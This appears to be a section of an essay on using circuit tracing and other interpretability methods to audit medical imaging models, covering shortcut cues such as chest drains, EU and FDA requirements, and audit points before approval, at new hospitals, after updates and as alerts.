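In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued that current explanation methods can't justify a decision about an individual patient. A heatmap shows where a model found evidence but not what the evidence was, and doctors may assume that the model saw what they would have looked for. Explanation methods are also imperfect, so a doctor who can't tell whether the diagnosis is right has a second uncertain output to judge. They recommended rigorous validation, both on the developer's own data and elsewhere, and advised against requiring clinical models to be explainable.

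Circuit tracing answers part of this argument, because patching tests whether a signal affects the model's output. If replacing the signal from a drain removes patient C's flag, that signal contributed to the flag. But somebody still has to work out that the signal stands for a drain. The traced circuit can also change with the tracing method, and a circuit for one patient may depend on a single edited image. The argument therefore also holds for circuits for individual decisions, at least for now.

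Validation measures accuracy only for the groups somebody has thought to label. In Oakden-Rayner's pneumothorax study, the overall AUROC didn't show the problem with untreated patients, which became clear only after a radiologist labelled the chest drains. Testing at another hospital doesn't always help, because some shortcuts are common to many hospitals.

Internal analysis might reveal cues that nobody has labelled, such as the heart monitor electrodes that Fel and colleagues found. This is the best reason to look inside a model that has already passed its external tests.

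Circuit evidence isn't a reason to do fewer of those tests. A feature may contribute to the score without doing harm, and a feature that nobody can name is hard to act on. The radiologist in Oakden-Rayner's study found an unlabelled group without internal analysis, by reviewing the model's mistakes. Circuit analysis and testing work best in sequence. If an auditor finds that a feature for electrodes raises the pneumothorax score, someone can label a few hundred X-rays for electrodes and compare the error rates with and without them. That comparison shows how much the shortcut matters to patients, and a hospital can understand it without knowing about circuits.

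### What regulators ask for

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, which include many medical devices. According to Barbosa, Carvalho and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, developers of these systems must give users enough information to interpret the outputs, understand the limitations and oversee the system effectively. The Act doesn't prescribe heatmaps or any other method of explanation. A developer could submit circuit evidence to support an application, but the Act doesn't require it.

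As passed in 2024, the Act would apply these requirements to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until August 2028 at the latest.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has called on developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible, so that clinicians can review the reasoning behind its output. But in Jabbour and colleagues' study, clinicians' accuracy recovered little when heatmaps showed that the biased models were using irrelevant areas of the image. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices focuses on other evidence, including descriptions of the model and its data, test results for different groups of patients, and plans for monitoring. Neither regulator appears to require evidence about which internal features produce a diagnosis.

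Ud Din and colleagues argue that regulators shouldn't assume every explanation makes a device safer. The same applies to circuits. Requiring developers to submit a circuit would achieve little unless the rule also specified how to test it, because a developer can trace a neat circuit that leaves out half of the evidence.

### Where an audit might fit

An audit could take place at four points in a model's life:

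| Use | What the audit needs | What ordinary testing already provides |
|---|---|---|
| Before approval | The weights, edited pairs of X-rays, and radiologists to check the edits and name the features | Accuracy overall, in known subgroups and at other hospitals |
| At a new hospital | The weights or the developer's help, several thousand local X-rays, and a radiologist to review any differences | Accuracy on a labelled local sample |
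| After a software update | Both versions of the weights, one set of edited pairs, and a radiologist to review changed results | Accuracy of both versions, and a list of the diagnoses that changed |
| As an alert for unusual cases | Activations for every new X-ray, a reviewed set of past cases, and radiologists' time for the alerts | The model's score, and the doctor's own reading |

### Before approval

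This is the most practical time for an audit, because the developer has the weights and can still retrain the model. The radiologists' work would be manageable. If an auditor chose 200 X-rays and made the same three edited copies of each as for patient A, a radiologist who spent a minute on each copy could check all 600 in ten hours. About 39 of the copies would be faulty if 93.5% of the edits were valid, the rate that Afaq and Raza reported for their editor. The real number would probably be higher, because removing drains is harder than removing disease.

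For a known shortcut such as drains, much of this analysis is unnecessary. An auditor can compare the model's accuracy across patients grouped by whether they have the disease and whether they have a drain, or run the edited X-rays through the model and look only at the scores. Neither test requires access to the model's weights. Tracing the circuit is worthwhile when the auditor doesn't know what to edit, or when the developer wants to know which part of the network to correct.

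An outside auditor may not have access to a model's weights, which are usually a company's property. In that case, the developer could search the model's internals for suspected cues and give the auditor a list to test independently. This would be weaker evidence than an audit with full access, because the developer has an incentive to leave some cues out.

### At a new hospital

A model can perform worse when the equipment changes. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (Borra, Dey and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of prostate MRI from 13 European centres. When models trained on scans from one manufacturer or protocol were tested on scans from another, the AUROC fell by 0.05 on average. A hospital can detect such a fall by testing the model on its own labelled images, without examining the model's internals.

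Models are harder to test on rare groups of patients. If 5% of a hospital's X-rays show a pneumothorax and 80% of those patients have drains, a sample of 1,000 X-rays will contain only about ten untreated cases. The hospital couldn't reliably tell a model that catches 90% of these cases from one that catches 70%.

Internal measurements could help here because they don't require diagnoses. Moving a model to another hospital doesn't change its weights, but the new hospital's X-rays may activate different features. Suppose the tube feature contributed heavily to 40% of pneumothorax flags during development and to 60% at the new hospital. An auditor could discover this from thousands of unlabelled X-rays and then ask a radiologist to review some of the extra cases.

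The change would show which X-rays to label first, and labelling 200 well-chosen images may be more informative than labelling 1,000 at random. It wouldn't prove that the model had become less accurate, because the new hospital might treat more patients with chest drains.

### After a software update

Retraining can change how a model reaches its answers without changing its AUROC. One check is to run both versions on the same X-rays and review every diagnosis that changed. This needs no access to the weights, and it detects changes for individual patients that an overall score would hide. But it can't detect when the model reaches the same diagnosis for a different reason.

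Edited X-rays can show whether an update has changed what a model relies on. Suppose that removing the pneumothorax from patient A's X-ray while keeping the drain lowers the weighted sum from 5 to 2 in the old version, but only from 5 to 4 in the new one. Both versions flag A, but the new one depends much less on the lung. A hospital could keep a fixed set of checked edits and repeat the test after each update, as long as the software reports scores and not just flags.

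Comparing the circuits themselves would be harder. If the developer retrained the network from new starting weights, unit 17 in the new version might be unrelated to unit 17 in the old one, so simply measuring the overlap between the two lists of parts would be meaningless. If the developer only slightly adjusted the existing weights, the parts might still correspond, but the auditor would have to check.

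The FDA lets manufacturers get some planned changes approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes and how the manufacturer will test them. One of those tests could use a set of edited X-rays.

### As an alert for unusual cases

The most ambitious use would be to warn a doctor when the model reaches a diagnosis in an unusual way. Full circuit tracing is poorly suited to this, because someone would have to check an edited image for every new patient. A method like Dreyer and colleagues' PCX, which compares each feature's contribution to a diagnosis with its contributions for earlier patients, could run automatically.

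Even a fairly good alert would produce many false alarms. Suppose 100 of 1,000 flags are wrong, and the alert picks out half of the wrong flags and 10% of the right ones. Doctors would get 140 alerts, 90 of them for correct flags. Doctors might soon start to ignore the alerts.

Some of these false alarms could also be dangerous. PCX can class an untreated patient like B as unusual just because they have no drain, and an alert could then lead the doctor to doubt a correct and urgent diagnosis. Comparing B only with earlier untreated patients would reduce this risk, but there may not be many of them, and the software would need to identify reliably which patients have drains.

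An alert should therefore do more than flag a case as unusual. For patient C, it could show that the score depends mainly on the drain and include an instruction to check the edge of the lung. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study had to work out for themselves what a bright area meant, and a specific instruction would remove that step. Researchers would have to test this in a trial that includes wrong diagnoses and measures how often doctors correct them and how often the alerts lead doctors to abandon correct ones.
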